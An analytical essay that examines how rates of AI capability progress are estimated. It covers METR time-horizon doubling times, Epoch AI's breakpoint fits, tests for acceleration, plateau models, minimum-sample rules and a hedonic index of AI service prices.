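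Some evidence of a faster trend doesn't depend on choosing a start date after seeing the data. In March 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the newest model in their data, Kwa and colleagues reported a doubling time of about seven months and added that the trend might have accelerated in 2024. Later models provide a test of that suspicion. At one doubling every seven months, the best horizon would have risen from 60 minutes to about 146 by the release of Opus 4.5. At METR's later estimate of one doubling every 88.6 days, it would have risen to about 508. METR measured 320, which corresponds to a doubling time of 113 days. This is closer to the faster trend, but the two measured horizons are uncertain enough that the gap from seven months is only about 1.6 standard errors.

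The other reading is that the fit since 2024 mostly follows noise or a temporary boost. A one-off jump can produce a steep slope in a short window. If scores jump by J when a fraction f of a window of length L remains, the fitted slope rises by 6f(1 − f)·J/L, even if the rate is the same before and after the jump. In a window of a year and a half, a jump of 2.3 doublings at the midpoint would raise a rate of 1.9 doublings a year to 4.1, which is the whole difference between METR's slowest and fastest figures. The effect would disappear once the window had moved past the jump.

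A temporary boost has plausible causes. Epoch AI notes that within the same few months of 2024, models began to produce reasoning text, developers let them compute for longer before answering, and training relied more heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Spending on such training can grow very quickly while it is a small part of the budget, but not once it is a large part. Todd makes a similar point about Mythos Preview, whose lead may come from an unusually large increase in training compute. Such an increase would make some capabilities arrive earlier without speeding up the progress that follows.

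The nearly flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes may also have raised the rate measured from 2024, because doublings within it require little gain in ability. About 43% of the doublings between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5 fall within that stretch, compared with about 30% of those between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. The effect is probably small, because Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores closely match the logarithm of METR's horizons.

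The two readings can both be partly right. In Epoch AI's analysis, the curve that predicted best has a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and a trend two to three times as steep afterwards. Several other curves predicted nearly as well, and Epoch AI declined to name a precise rate. If there was a jump, 88.6 days is too short a doubling time for the progress after it, and if the slope also changed lastingly, 196.5 days is too long. METR's figure since 2023 falls between the two, but partly because its window mixes a flat year with a steep one, so it isn't a reliable estimate of the current rate either.

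Another year of scores would normally help to separate these possibilities. But the January suite can't reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours, and even at METR's slowest rate the best horizon would have passed that limit by November 2026. The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced that month are therefore very important for estimating the rate.

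## Detecting a change in the rate

Analysts can fit a line with one bend to the whole series and estimate the date of the bend, called the breakpoint, from the data. This avoids choosing a start date by eye. But the method finds a best breakpoint in any series, even one whose true trend is straight, so analysts have to test whether the rate really changed.

### Fitting a line with one bend

The usual equation is

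y = a + b·x + d·max(0, x − τ)

where τ is the breakpoint. The last term is zero before τ, so the slope is b before the breakpoint and b + d after it, and the two segments meet at τ. For any given τ, ordinary least squares gives a, b and d. A computer repeats the fit for many candidate dates and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared errors.

Epoch AI applied this method to the ECI scores of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set a record. It tried 5,000 breakpoints between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the release dates, because a breakpoint near either end would leave too few models in one segment. Refitting the 17 published scores with a few of these breakpoints shows how the search works.

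| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 10.9 | 237 |
| 14 March 2023 | 7.7 | 12.4 | 216 |
| 29 February 2024 | 8.1 | 15.2 | 141 |
| 8 April 2024 (best) | 8.3 | 15.5 | 138 |
| 24 May 2024 | 8.6 | 15.8 | 141 |
| 12 September 2024 | 9.1 | 16.8 | 159 |
| 17 December 2024 | 9.6 | 17.7 | 181 |

The second slope is 1.85 times the first, which Epoch AI reports as a 90% acceleration. The date of the change is uncertain, because any breakpoint from late February to late May 2024 fits almost as well as the one in the table's best row.

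To measure the uncertainty, Epoch AI resampled the data many times and repeated the whole fit each time. The resulting 90% intervals are 6 to 11 points a year for the first slope, 13 to 18 for the second, and 1.3 to 3.1 for the acceleration ratio. The interval for the breakpoint runs from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. It ends before OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, although Epoch AI links the acceleration to models of this kind.

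Epoch AI also ran the search on METR's time horizon and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, but gave no interval for it. If the horizon had been doubling every 200 days, a 40% steeper slope would mean a doubling every 143 days. A forum post on METR's data, *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations so here*, reports an earlier best breakpoint, March 2024 for the 50% horizon and April 2024 for the 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues had suspected that the doubling time fell from seven months to four, which Ho and colleagues treated as a 75% increase in the slope. *METR time horizons now 10x year* describes that suspicion as speculative, with only six data points behind it.

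### Why a searched breakpoint needs a stricter test

*I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, another forum post, sets out to check whether a line with a bend fits METR's data better than a straight one, and says that if it doesn't, the change in trend is a fluke. But a better fit wouldn't be enough to show that the change is real. A straight line is a bent line with d = 0, so allowing a bend can never make the fit worse and nearly always improves it at least slightly. To count as evidence of a change, the improvement has to be larger than chance would usually produce.

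If an analyst had fixed the breakpoint in advance, then with 17 scores and three fitted coefficients, chance would produce a change in slope of more than 2.1 standard errors only 5% of the time. But an analyst who searches for the breakpoint reports the largest change among all the candidates, so chance produces a change of that size more often. Searching the 5,000 candidates is like running several separate tests rather than 5,000, because two breakpoints a day apart give almost the same fit.

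In 1993 the econometrician Donald Andrews worked out critical values for detecting a break at an unknown date. When the search for a change in one coefficient covers the middle 70% of a long series, the change must reach about 2.9 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 1.96 for a date fixed in advance. The critical value rises further as the search extends toward the ends of the series, where a segment contains few observations. In 1998 Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the theory to several breaks at unknown dates. Their procedure tests one break against none, then two against one, and so on.

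The exact critical value depends on the kind of break and on the dates in the data. The results below are for Epoch AI's 17 dates and a line that bends without jumping. They come from an upper bound that allows for the overlap between neighbouring candidates and assumes independent, normally distributed errors.

| | Breakpoint fixed in advance | Breakpoint found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Change needed at the 5% level | 2.1 standard errors | about 3.0 standard errors |
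| False alarms if the threshold is 2.1 | 5% | up to about 21% |
| Probability of a change as large as Epoch AI's, by chance | 0.7% | about 3% |

Epoch AI's change of 7.1 points a year is 3.2 times its standard error, so it narrowly passes the stricter test. However, the test assumes that the scores are independent, and record-setting scores are not. Several of the models are also closely related.

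Epoch AI compared the straight and bent lines using two information criteria, AIC and BIC. Both fall as the fit gets closer and rise with each added parameter, so lower values are better. Adding the bend lowered AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. Epoch AI converts these differences into an evidence ratio of 13.5 and a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favour of the bend. Both criteria treat the breakpoint as an ordinary parameter, so they penalize the search for it too little. By the same upper bound as before, selecting by AIC would give a bent line for up to 30% of perfectly straight trends observed at these 17 dates, and selecting by BIC for up to 15%. The usual small-sample correction to AIC also cuts the evidence ratio from 13.5 to about 2.

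The bent line had the better AIC in 90% of Epoch AI's 2,000 resampled datasets and the better BIC in about 80%. This is good evidence that the bend doesn't depend on one or two models. It is weaker evidence that the bend is real, because if the original 17 scores showed a bend by chance, most of the resampled datasets would show it too.

### The weakness of scores from before 2023

Four of the 17 record-setters (Gopher, GLaM, Megatron-Turing NLG and GPT-3.5) came out before 2023. Epoch AI normally excludes models this old from the ECI because they have few benchmark scores. For this analysis it accepted models with as few as three scores, although every record-setter had at least four. The intervals are wide, from 82 to 110 for Gopher and from 94 to 127 for Megatron-Turing NLG. In its newsletter, Epoch AI urged caution with all estimates from before 2023.

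These four models strongly affect the first slope. In the table, the breakpoint stays in April 2024 and only the start of the series varies.

| First model in the series | Points a year before | Points a year after | Acceleration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, December 2021 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 |
| LLaMA-65B, February 2023 | 10.6 | 16.0 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.7 | 16.2 | 6.0 |

If we exclude models from before 2023, the first record-setter is Meta's LLaMA-65B, with a score of 109. OpenAI released GPT-4, which scores 126, 18 days later. Early progress therefore looks rapid when the data include LLaMA-65B but nearly flat when they start with GPT-4, because the top score barely rose over the following year.

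Epoch AI states that excluding the older data doesn't substantially change its conclusions. This is true of the later rate, which stays close to 16 points a year in every row. The acceleration ratio is much less reliable, because it also depends on the earlier slope, which a few early scores can change fourfold.

### How soon an acceleration becomes detectable

Ho and colleagues ran the same kind of search on their original capability scale and found a breakpoint in April 2024. The slope was 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after it, equivalent to about 8.4 and 16.4 ECI points a year. This agrees with Epoch AI's result but doesn't independently confirm it, because both analyses use Epoch AI's benchmark data and nearly the same method.

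They also tested how quickly such a search would detect a future acceleration. They used simulated data, where they knew the true trend. Capabilities improved at a constant rate and then suddenly sped up, while benchmark difficulty rose steadily. One example had 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks, and each model took a random quarter of the benchmarks. The program received only the benchmark scores. From these it reconstructed the capabilities, found the record-setters and fitted a line with one bend. It flagged an acceleration if the acceleration ratio exceeded a threshold.

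The program detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months when noise was moderate and all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on the delay, which was about four times as long at the highest noise level as at the lowest. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, a fourfold or eightfold acceleration was hardly easier to detect than a doubling.

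The program's speed came with frequent false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated trends without any acceleration, it still raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. If the program never misses a real acceleration, an alarm is right 72% of the time when accelerations and steady trends are equally likely beforehand, and 23% of the time when only one trend in ten accelerates. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend the program for flagging possible accelerations for closer study, not as proof, and suggest that methods from sequential testing might do better.

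Real data are also less favourable than the simulation. In the example, each model's capability typically differs from the trend by 0.05 units, or about 1.2 ECI points. Epoch AI's 17 record scores differ from its best-fitting bent line by about 3 points, mostly because of the oldest models. The 2024 acceleration also would not have counted under the program's rule, because its ratio of 1.95 is below the threshold of 2.

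### A jump in level or a change of slope

A bent line is continuous, so it represents any sudden gain as a change of slope. A sudden gain also distorts the slope of a single straight line. By the formula in the previous section, a jump of 4 points halfway through a one-year window adds 6 × ½ × ½ × 4, or 6 points a year, to the fitted slope. Someone who extrapolated that slope would expect the one-off gain to repeat every year.

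In a fit with a bend, where the two segments have to meet, a jump in the score also moves the breakpoint earlier. Suppose the slope rises from b₁ to b₂ and the score jumps by J on the same day. The segments then meet roughly where the earlier and later trend lines cross, which is J/(b₂ − b₁) years before the real change. With Epoch AI's slopes, a jump of 3 points at the release of the first reasoning models in September 2024 would be enough to put the breakpoint in April. The five-month gap between the estimated breakpoint and the release of these models is therefore not evidence that they didn't cause the change.

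The table compares the possibilities using the same 17 scores, with the jump on 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini.

| Description of the trend | Points a year before | Points a year after | Jump (points) | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 10.9 | 10.9 | None | 48.8 |
| Bend in April 2024 | 8.3 | 15.5 | None | 43.6 |
| Jump, same slope throughout | 8.8 | 8.8 | 7.1 | 44.2 |
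| Jump and new slope | 8.3 | 13.5 | 4.7 | 43.0 |

The last three descriptions fit almost equally well. Once the fit allows for a jump, the slopes differ by only 1.6 standard errors. The record-setting scores up to the end of 2025 were therefore good evidence that something had changed in 2024, but they didn't show whether the rate had risen permanently.

Later scores distinguish the descriptions better, because the forecasts from a jump and from a higher slope diverge over time. For 3 September 2026, the fit with a jump and no change of slope predicts a record of 158, the bent line predicts 167, and the fit with both changes predicts 164. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that day, scores 167. That score comes from a later edition of the ECI, but revisions between editions have usually been small for recent models (o1's score moved by 0.4 points). The result therefore counts strongly against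 a single jump followed by the old rate, though it doesn't rule out a second jump in 2026.

A change in the measuring scale can also look like a change in the rate. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the relationship between task length and difficulty may not hold for tasks longer than those METR has used so far. If difficulty barely rises with length over some range of longer tasks, models will pass through that range quickly and the time horizon will appear to accelerate. A breakpoint in the horizon is therefore more convincing if it also appears in a measure that doesn't rely on task length, as the 2024 breakpoint did.

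### Whether straight lines are enough

The rate of progress may not change at a single date. In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI compared eight curves, listed here roughly from slowest to fastest growth.

- A single straight line
- Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models
- A straight line with at most one breakpoint
- A line whose slope rises with the logarithm of time
- A quadratic curve
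- A power law
- An exponential curve
- A hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date

It fitted them to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Because the time horizon was already log-transformed, an exponential curve fitted to it means that the horizon in minutes grows faster than exponentially.

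A more flexible curve usually fits old data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their six-month forecasts, using the expanding windows from the previous section. It also checked how stable the ranking was by leaving out single observations, or blocks of 10% of the days. A curve counted as one of the best if it beat the top-ranked curve overall in at least 5% of these checks.

On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the best forecasts came from fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models. The line for reasoning models has the jump and the two to three times steeper trend mentioned earlier. Several accelerating curves also forecast well on each measure, so Epoch AI gave no precise rate.

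A ratio of two to three is higher than the 1.6 from the jump-and-slope fit above (13.5 divided by 8.3), and the choice of early models can explain much of the difference. The ECI data in the April study begin with GPT-3.5 in March 2022, while the 17-score series also includes three weaker models that came before it. Without those three, the first slope in the series falls from 8.3 to 4.5 points a year, and the ratio rises to 3.0.

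On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best forecasts, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because models have only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, a setting that developers haven't targeted in recent training. It also notes that the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone unnoticed.

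The exception matters because the other three measures are similar. They concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks. The agreement among the three measures is also weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because they test many of the same models and the ECI includes mathematics benchmarks.

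Unlike the remaining curves, the split between reasoning and other models relies on hindsight. Epoch AI knew in 2026 that reasoning models had been important, but a forecaster in early 2024 could not have drawn the second line. The test shows that the split describes the period well, but it doesn't show that anyone could have used it to predict the acceleration.

The accelerating curves are hard to choose between because they nearly coincide over the period they are fitted to. If a bent line's slope rises by 7 points a year halfway through a four-year window, about the size of the change in the ECI, the best-fitting quadratic curve stays within 1.3 points of the line throughout the window. By comparison, the 90% interval for Gemini 3 Pro, the last record-setter in Epoch AI's 2025 data, is about 7 points wide. The bent line and the quadratic are 5.6 points apart one year after the window ends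 and 13.6 points apart after two years.

### The case for a plateau

Some researchers see the same data as the middle of an S-shaped curve. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted such a curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models up to November 2025. Their equation is

h = γ · σ(δ₁·x + δ₂)

where h is the horizon in minutes, x is the release date and γ is the ceiling. Growth in minutes is fastest at the inflection point, when the horizon is half the ceiling. Kwa and colleagues had reported that an S-curve put this point far in the future. Ge and colleagues got 6 June 2025, which was already in the past when they published in February 2026.

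The mean squared error of their curve was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison unfairly favours the S-curve, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted their curve to minutes and judged both curves in minutes, but METR had fitted its exponential to logarithms. The S-curve also has one more parameter, and they tested each curve only on scores used to fit it.

Fitting in minutes gives the early models almost no weight. A curve with a ceiling of about 210 minutes and the published inflection point closely reproduces the reported error. This curve puts the first GPT-4 at about half a minute, although METR had measured it at more than five minutes on the task suite then in use. Being off by a factor of ten is a large error on a log scale, but in minutes it is small compared with the errors for the 2025 models.

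Later models have exceeded the predicted plateau of 210 minutes (3.5 hours). METR measured Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released five days after the newest of the 15 models, at 289 minutes on the old task suite. Claude Opus 4.6 followed at 719 minutes, and even the lower end of its wide interval, 5 hours, is above the plateau. METR's strictest correction for noisy task lengths and public tasks reduces the Opus 4.6 estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes, which is still above the plateau.

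Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, in which a system's horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. They argue that each technology improves rapidly at first and then levels off, but a new one can take over before the old one levels off. They prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves keeps growing roughly exponentially, at a declining rate, until the last one levels off. Under this model, an exponential trend in past data would not be evidence that growth will continue without another breakthrough.

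In this second model, the inflection point for base models is in November 2024 and the one for reasoning is in June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's trend until about 3 July 2026, so the high scores of early 2026 are not evidence against it. METR's horizons provide no clear test after that date, because they are unreliable above 16 hours on the January suite. The ECI provides an indirect test. Astra's September score was in line with the rate since 2024, which makes a general plateau by that summer unlikely, although two months is a short time to see a gradual slowdown.

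This second model's advantage is smaller than the published errors suggest. Its mean squared error was 204, compared with 2,875 for a version with exponential curves for both base models and reasoning. But if the reasoning part is set to zero, the exponential version becomes METR's curve, which had an error of 340. The exponential version could therefore have had an error of 340 or less if Ge and colleagues had fitted it to minimise this error. They fitted it to the individual task results instead, so the ranking partly reflects the fitting method rather than the shape of the curve.

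A later version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a more assertive title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its stated aim is still to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast. Its claim about fragility has held up better than the fitted curve. Whether breakthroughs will keep arriving depends on research, and it can't be predicted from a fit to release dates.

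### Curves that agree about the past

A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data from early 2026 supports the modest claim using a different method. It fitted task difficulty, model ability and the trend over time together, rather than first estimating a horizon for each AI model and then drawing a line through the estimates. This carries the uncertainty in each model's ability into the trend. It also lets tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, and they differed considerably. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as a typical task 4.7 times longer.

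The reanalysis measured ability on a logarithmic scale of task length and compared four trends: a straight line, a quadratic curve, a power law and a curve that levels off. All four described the results up to GPT-5.2 in December 2025 about equally well. Their scores for predicting left-out results differed by at most about six points, and their predicted probabilities had the same error.

A METR researcher objected that the other curves would probably fit poorly if the data went back to GPT-2 in 2019. The reanalysis then added the older models, and the difference in predictive scores shrank to about three points. None of the four smooth curves fit the change of pace in 2024 well, and the reanalysis didn't test a line with a breakpoint, so it doesn't contradict Epoch AI's finding of an acceleration. It shows how little one could infer from METR's data about the path afterwards.

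The forecasts differ far more than the fits. For tasks that a model completes with 80% probability, an equal mix of the quadratic curve and the power law reaches a horizon of 125 years in 2030 or 2031. That horizon is used as a threshold in forecasts of automated coding. The straight line reaches it about 1.7 years later, and the curve that levels off almost never reaches even one month. Because the fits are so similar, the choice between these forecasts depends mostly on what the forecaster believed before seeing the data.

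## How many observations a published rate needs

A straight line has two coefficients, a level and a slope, so it fits any two models' scores exactly, however noisy the scores are. The residuals are zero and R² is 1. The fit gives a rate but no margin of error, because two scores can't show how far a typical model lies from the trend.

A third model barely helps. Suppose three models released six months apart score 140, 148 and 155. The fitted line rises by 15 points a year with an R² of 0.999, but the 95% interval for the slope runs from about 8 to 22. The interval is wide because three points often lie close to a line by luck, and about one time in 12 their scatter around the fitted line is less than a tenth of the true scatter. Statisticians allow for this by using the t-distribution, so with three points they multiply the standard error by 12.7 instead of the usual 1.96.

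### How the margin shrinks

The table applies the earlier standard-error formula to models spaced evenly over one year, assuming a typical score lies 1 ECI point from the trend. All margins are in ECI points per year.

| Models | Standard error | Multiplier | 95% margin | Scatter doubled or span halved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.41 | 12.7 | ±18 | ±36 | ±72 |
| 4 | 1.34 | 4.30 | ±5.8 | ±12 | ±23 |
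| 5 | 1.26 | 3.18 | ±4.0 | ±8.1 | ±16 |
| 6 | 1.20 | 2.78 | ±3.3 | ±6.6 | ±13 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 2.31 | ±2.3 | ±4.6 | ±9.1 |

If the estimated rate is 15 points a year, three models give an interval from −3 to 33, which doesn't rule out a decline. Four models give 9 to 21, and ten give 13 to 17.

The standard error hardly changes between three models and four, so nearly all of the improvement in the margin comes from knowing the scatter better. An analyst who already knew the scatter, say from a longer series, would have a margin of only ±2.8 with three models. This shortcut is valid if the new scores are as noisy as the old ones, but METR's widening intervals show that they may not be.

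A scatter of 1 point is optimistic. Epoch AI's 17 record scores lie about 3 points from the best-fitting bent line, though mostly because of the oldest models. Halving the span usually halves the number of models too. Going from ten models in a year to five in six months widens the margin from ±2.3 to ±8.1.

Claims of acceleration need even more data, because they compare two uncertain rates. The ECI's slope, for example, was roughly 8 points a year before 2024 and 15 after. If two consecutive years had these rates and a separate line were fitted to each, four models in each year would be enough for the difference to exceed its 95% margin when the scatter is 1 point. With a scatter of 2 points, each year would need eight models, and even then the measured difference would fall within the margin nearly half the time.

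### Why ten models can count as five

These margins assume independent errors. Suppose an analyst has five scores and enters each one twice, perhaps because each model comes in two versions that perform identically. The software then calculates the margin from ten observations instead of five, and the margin shrinks from ±4.0 to ±1.8, even though the duplicates add no information.

The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give the same precision. In this example it is five. In a long series where each error has a correlation of r with the next one,

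effective sample size ≈ n · (1 − r)/(1 + r)

If the correlation r between neighbouring models is 0.5, the effective number of observations is a third of n. The loss is smaller in short series, where ten evenly spaced models with this correlation count as about five independent ones. Such correlations are plausible when neighbouring models share a base model, a training method or a weakness in the same benchmark. Daily series are an extreme case, because a year of daily values may contain only half a dozen releases.

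Correlated errors can make the slope estimate more precise. If every pair of models has the same correlation ρ between their errors, the standard error of the slope is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), because the shared part of the error moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. This is why Kwa and colleagues were more confident in their trend than in any single horizon.

Adding models doesn't reduce errors that come from the tasks and affect new models more than old ones. Ten more models tested on the same few long tasks would have the same error.

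### Four possible rules

A publisher could set any of four requirements, each of which catches a different problem: a minimum number of models, a minimum time span, a maximum width for the rate's uncertainty interval, or a rate that changes little when any one model is dropped.

A minimum count doesn't account for timing. Ten models released within three months, with a scatter of 1 point, leave a margin of ±9.1, which is wider than the margin from four models spread over a year. Adding a minimum span still isn't enough. A series with one model in January and nine in December covers a year and has a margin of ±2.5, almost as narrow as that of ten evenly spaced models. Without the January model, the margin would be ±29, and only the stability rule detects this dependence on a single model.

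The table applies the rules to the seven METR models from the section on fitting windows. A fit passes if it includes at least six models, spans at least one year, has a 95% margin of no more than a third of the rate, and gives a rate that changes by no more than 20% when any one model is dropped. These thresholds are illustrative, since none follows from the mathematics. All fits end with Claude Opus 4.5, and the margins are based on the scatter around each line rather than an assumed error of half a doubling.

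| First model in the fit | Models | Span (years) | Doubling time (days) | Margin, share of the rate | Largest change from dropping one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 7 | 2.7 | 131 | 36% | +26% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 6 | 2.1 | 104 | 26% | +15% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 5 | 1.5 | 90 | 32% | −25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 4 | 0.7 | 120 | 82% | +27% |

The first fit has the most models and the longest span, but it fails the rules on width and stability. Its margin is wider than the six-model fit's because the nearly flat year after GPT-4 doesn't match the steep rise that followed. An extra observation narrows the margin only if the line fits it reasonably well.

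The fit from November 2023 passes all four rules, but it leaves out the early model that makes the trend look slower. An analyst could have tried all four start dates and published only this one, and applying the rules wouldn't reveal it. The rules therefore don't replace fixing the window in advance or publishing the rate for every start date.

### What trackers and statistical agencies require

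Neither METR nor Epoch AI seems to have a public rule on how many models a rate needs. METR estimated the doubling time for the period since 2024 from about nine models and published it without an interval. Epoch AI came closest to setting a minimum in its comparison of trend curves, where it began forecasting tests only once each curve had at least four to five data points.

Four observations are a reasonable minimum for a forecasting test, because later scores show how wrong the early fits were. Four would be a poor minimum for publishing a rate, because a straight line fitted to four points leaves only two degrees of freedom, or spare pieces of information, for estimating the scatter. A quadratic curve leaves one, and the power law in Epoch AI's test, which has four coefficients, leaves none.

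Official statisticians have had to decide which estimates are reliable enough to publish for much longer. In many household surveys, Statistics Canada has used the coefficient of variation, the standard error divided by the estimate. Under its usual guidelines, estimates with a coefficient up to 16.5% can be released generally, those between 16.6% and 33.3% need a warning, and those above 33.3% are too unreliable to release. In 2017, the US National Center for Health Statistics adopted a different standard for proportions. It requires a sample size and an effective sample size of at least 30, limits the width of the confidence interval, and requires a statistician to review estimates with fewer than eight degrees of freedom.

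The Canadian rule fails badly for very short series. A rate of 15 fitted to three models with a scatter of 1 point has a coefficient of variation of 9%, which is low enough for general release under the rule, even though the rate's 95% interval includes zero. The rule works for surveys with many respondents, where the multiplier applied to the standard error to get that interval is close to 2.

The American minimum of 30 is instead too strict, because it would prevent the publication of almost any AI rate. METR measured only 14 models on its January 2026 suite, and AI trackers can't create more frontier models the way statistical agencies can interview more people. The threshold of eight degrees of freedom is more useful, and for a straight line it means ten models. If ten models span a year and scatter around the line by 1 point, the margin on a rate of 15 points a year is about 15%. METR's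 fit since 2024 has slightly fewer than ten models.

The middle category, estimates released with a warning, is probably the most useful part of official practice. If a tracker suppressed every rate with a wide interval, others would calculate their own from the public scores, often with less care. In the personal newsletter *AGI Progress Journal*, akimakimov gave a doubling time of 45.5 days for the six months to February 2026. At that rate, the time horizon would grow about 260-fold in a year. In the same issue, akimakimov gave 100 days for record-setting models since 2024 and attributed the difference from METR's 89 days to the smaller number of models in METR's fit.

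### The warning based on six models

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues wrote only that the trend "may have accelerated", and cautioned that their faster estimate was based on six data points. They estimated a doubling time of 143 days from the models of 2024, compared with 207 days over the long run. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, was also well above the long-run trend (p = 0.006). On SWE-bench Verified, a separate benchmark of software problems, the doubling time was around 70 days, though Kwa and colleagues suspected that the benchmark's time estimates were too short for the easier problems.

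If the six models were evenly spaced over a year and typically lay half a doubling from the fitted line, the 95% interval around the 143-day doubling time would run from 87 to about 409 days. That interval includes the long-run trend, so the cautious wording was right. It also includes nearly every faster estimate that METR has published since.

Results from later models supported the suspicion. By January 2026, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old task suite and 89 days on the new one. The earlier estimate from six models was correct about the direction of the change but too low on its size.

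Part of the later change came from new tasks rather than new models. On the new suite, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lowering the early estimates and raising the later ones makes the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and so reflect a slightly different trend. An interval based on the scatter of six models doesn't account for a change in the tasks.

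It is also unclear whether the faster rate has lasted. In the discussion below *METR Time Horizons*, a commenter argued that the 80% horizon stagnated after GPT-4, rose quickly until o3, and then returned to its earlier slope. Another pointed out that, on the same measure, Claude Opus 4.6 lies close to a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2. The post's author found this interesting but wanted a few more models before calling it a trend, since the 50% horizon showed no clear slowdown. Waiting was sensible because the slowdown rested on about as few models as the original acceleration.

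One successful warning doesn't show that six models are generally enough. Nobody keeps a list of the suspected accelerations that disappeared once there were more scores, and people are more likely to remember the ones that proved right.

### A price index that waits for its window to fill

The falling price of AI services offers a test of rules chosen in advance. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated how fast prices fall for models of the same quality. New models often cost about as much as the weaker ones they replace, so comparing each model's price with its own past price misses most of the decline. Zhu therefore fitted

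log price = α + β · capability + δₜ

where δₜ is a separate effect for each month t. The change in δₜ from one month to the next is the change in price at constant capability. Economists call this a hedonic regression.

Zhu filed a plan for the analysis after collecting the data but before estimating anything. The plan used rolling 13-month windows, each of which contributes only the change between its last two months. The index therefore needs at least 13 months of data to show any change. The price data begin in February 2024, so the first change is from January to February 2025.

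The plan also covered the price per completed task, which depends on both the price of text and how much of it a model produces. The data for this index begin in April 2025, so a 13-month window gives no movement until April 2026. In the first version of the paper, dated 1 September 2026, Zhu applied a rule that required 12 monthly movements. The 13-month window had five, so Zhu switched to a seven-month window, which had 11 movements between 12 monthly values. The estimated change in prices was a 63% annual rise with the seven-month window and a 60% annual fall with the 13-month window.

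The first version reported that the price per task had stopped falling. The current version withdraws that result and gives these estimates, based on data up to July 2026.

| Window | First month | Change in price per task, a year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven months | September 2025 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
| 13 months | March 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |
| All months in one regression | April 2025 | +36% | −46% to +326% |

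None of these estimates can distinguish a rise from a fall. The seven-month window was accepted because it had enough movements, but a limit on the interval's width would have rejected it.

The main reason is a shortage of independent information. Zhu's source measured each model's text use only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu applied that measurement to every earlier month, so about two-thirds of the monthly observations rest on a measurement taken later. Reusing one measurement adds rows to the dataset but no information about whether a model's text use changed.

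Zhu's index of prices per token (the unit of text that providers charge for) has a clearer result, but it also changed between versions. The first version reported that prices fell 52% a year (0.73 in natural logarithms) from January 2025 to August 2026. The current version ends in July and reports a fall of 40% a year (0.51), with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Going by these two rates, August alone accounted for about a third of the fall in the longer series.

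August was the only month with prices from live web pages instead of archived ones. Among 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median price change was zero, so Zhu concluded that the apparent fall came from the change of source. This is convincing, but Zhu decided to exclude August after seeing its result, overruling an earlier rule that would have kept it. Fixing a window in advance protects against choosing a favourable answer, but it can also commit the analyst to bad data. Zhu discloses the exception and reports the longer window as an alternative, which lets readers judge the choice for themselves.

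Even without August, the index depends on only a few events. The dataset has more than 21,000 price observations, but two of the 18 monthly changes account for half of the decline. Both occurred when cheap, capable models such as GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek-R1 entered the data. Starting one month later, in February 2025, lowers the rate from 0.51 to 0.43.

Zhu also tested stability by removing benchmarks rather than months. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones behaved differently for different generations of models, possibly because some models had seen the questions in training. Removing these six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998. But in the regression that treats capability scores as exact, removing them reduced the estimated annual decline from 0.89 to 0.38, because the regression uses the distances between models, which changed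 even though the order barely changed. Dropping one model at a time would not have revealed this, because the benchmarks affect every model's score.

### The cost of waiting and the cost of a false alarm

Waiting for more observations improves the estimate of a rate quickly at first. Suppose developers release one model every two months, progress is 15 ECI points a year, and the scatter is 1 point.

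| Months of data | Models | 95% margin (points a year) | Progress in the meantime (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | ±12 | 7.5 |
| 12 | 7 | ±2.9 | 15 |
| 18 | 10 | ±1.5 | 22.5 |
| 24 | 13 | ±1.0 | 30 |

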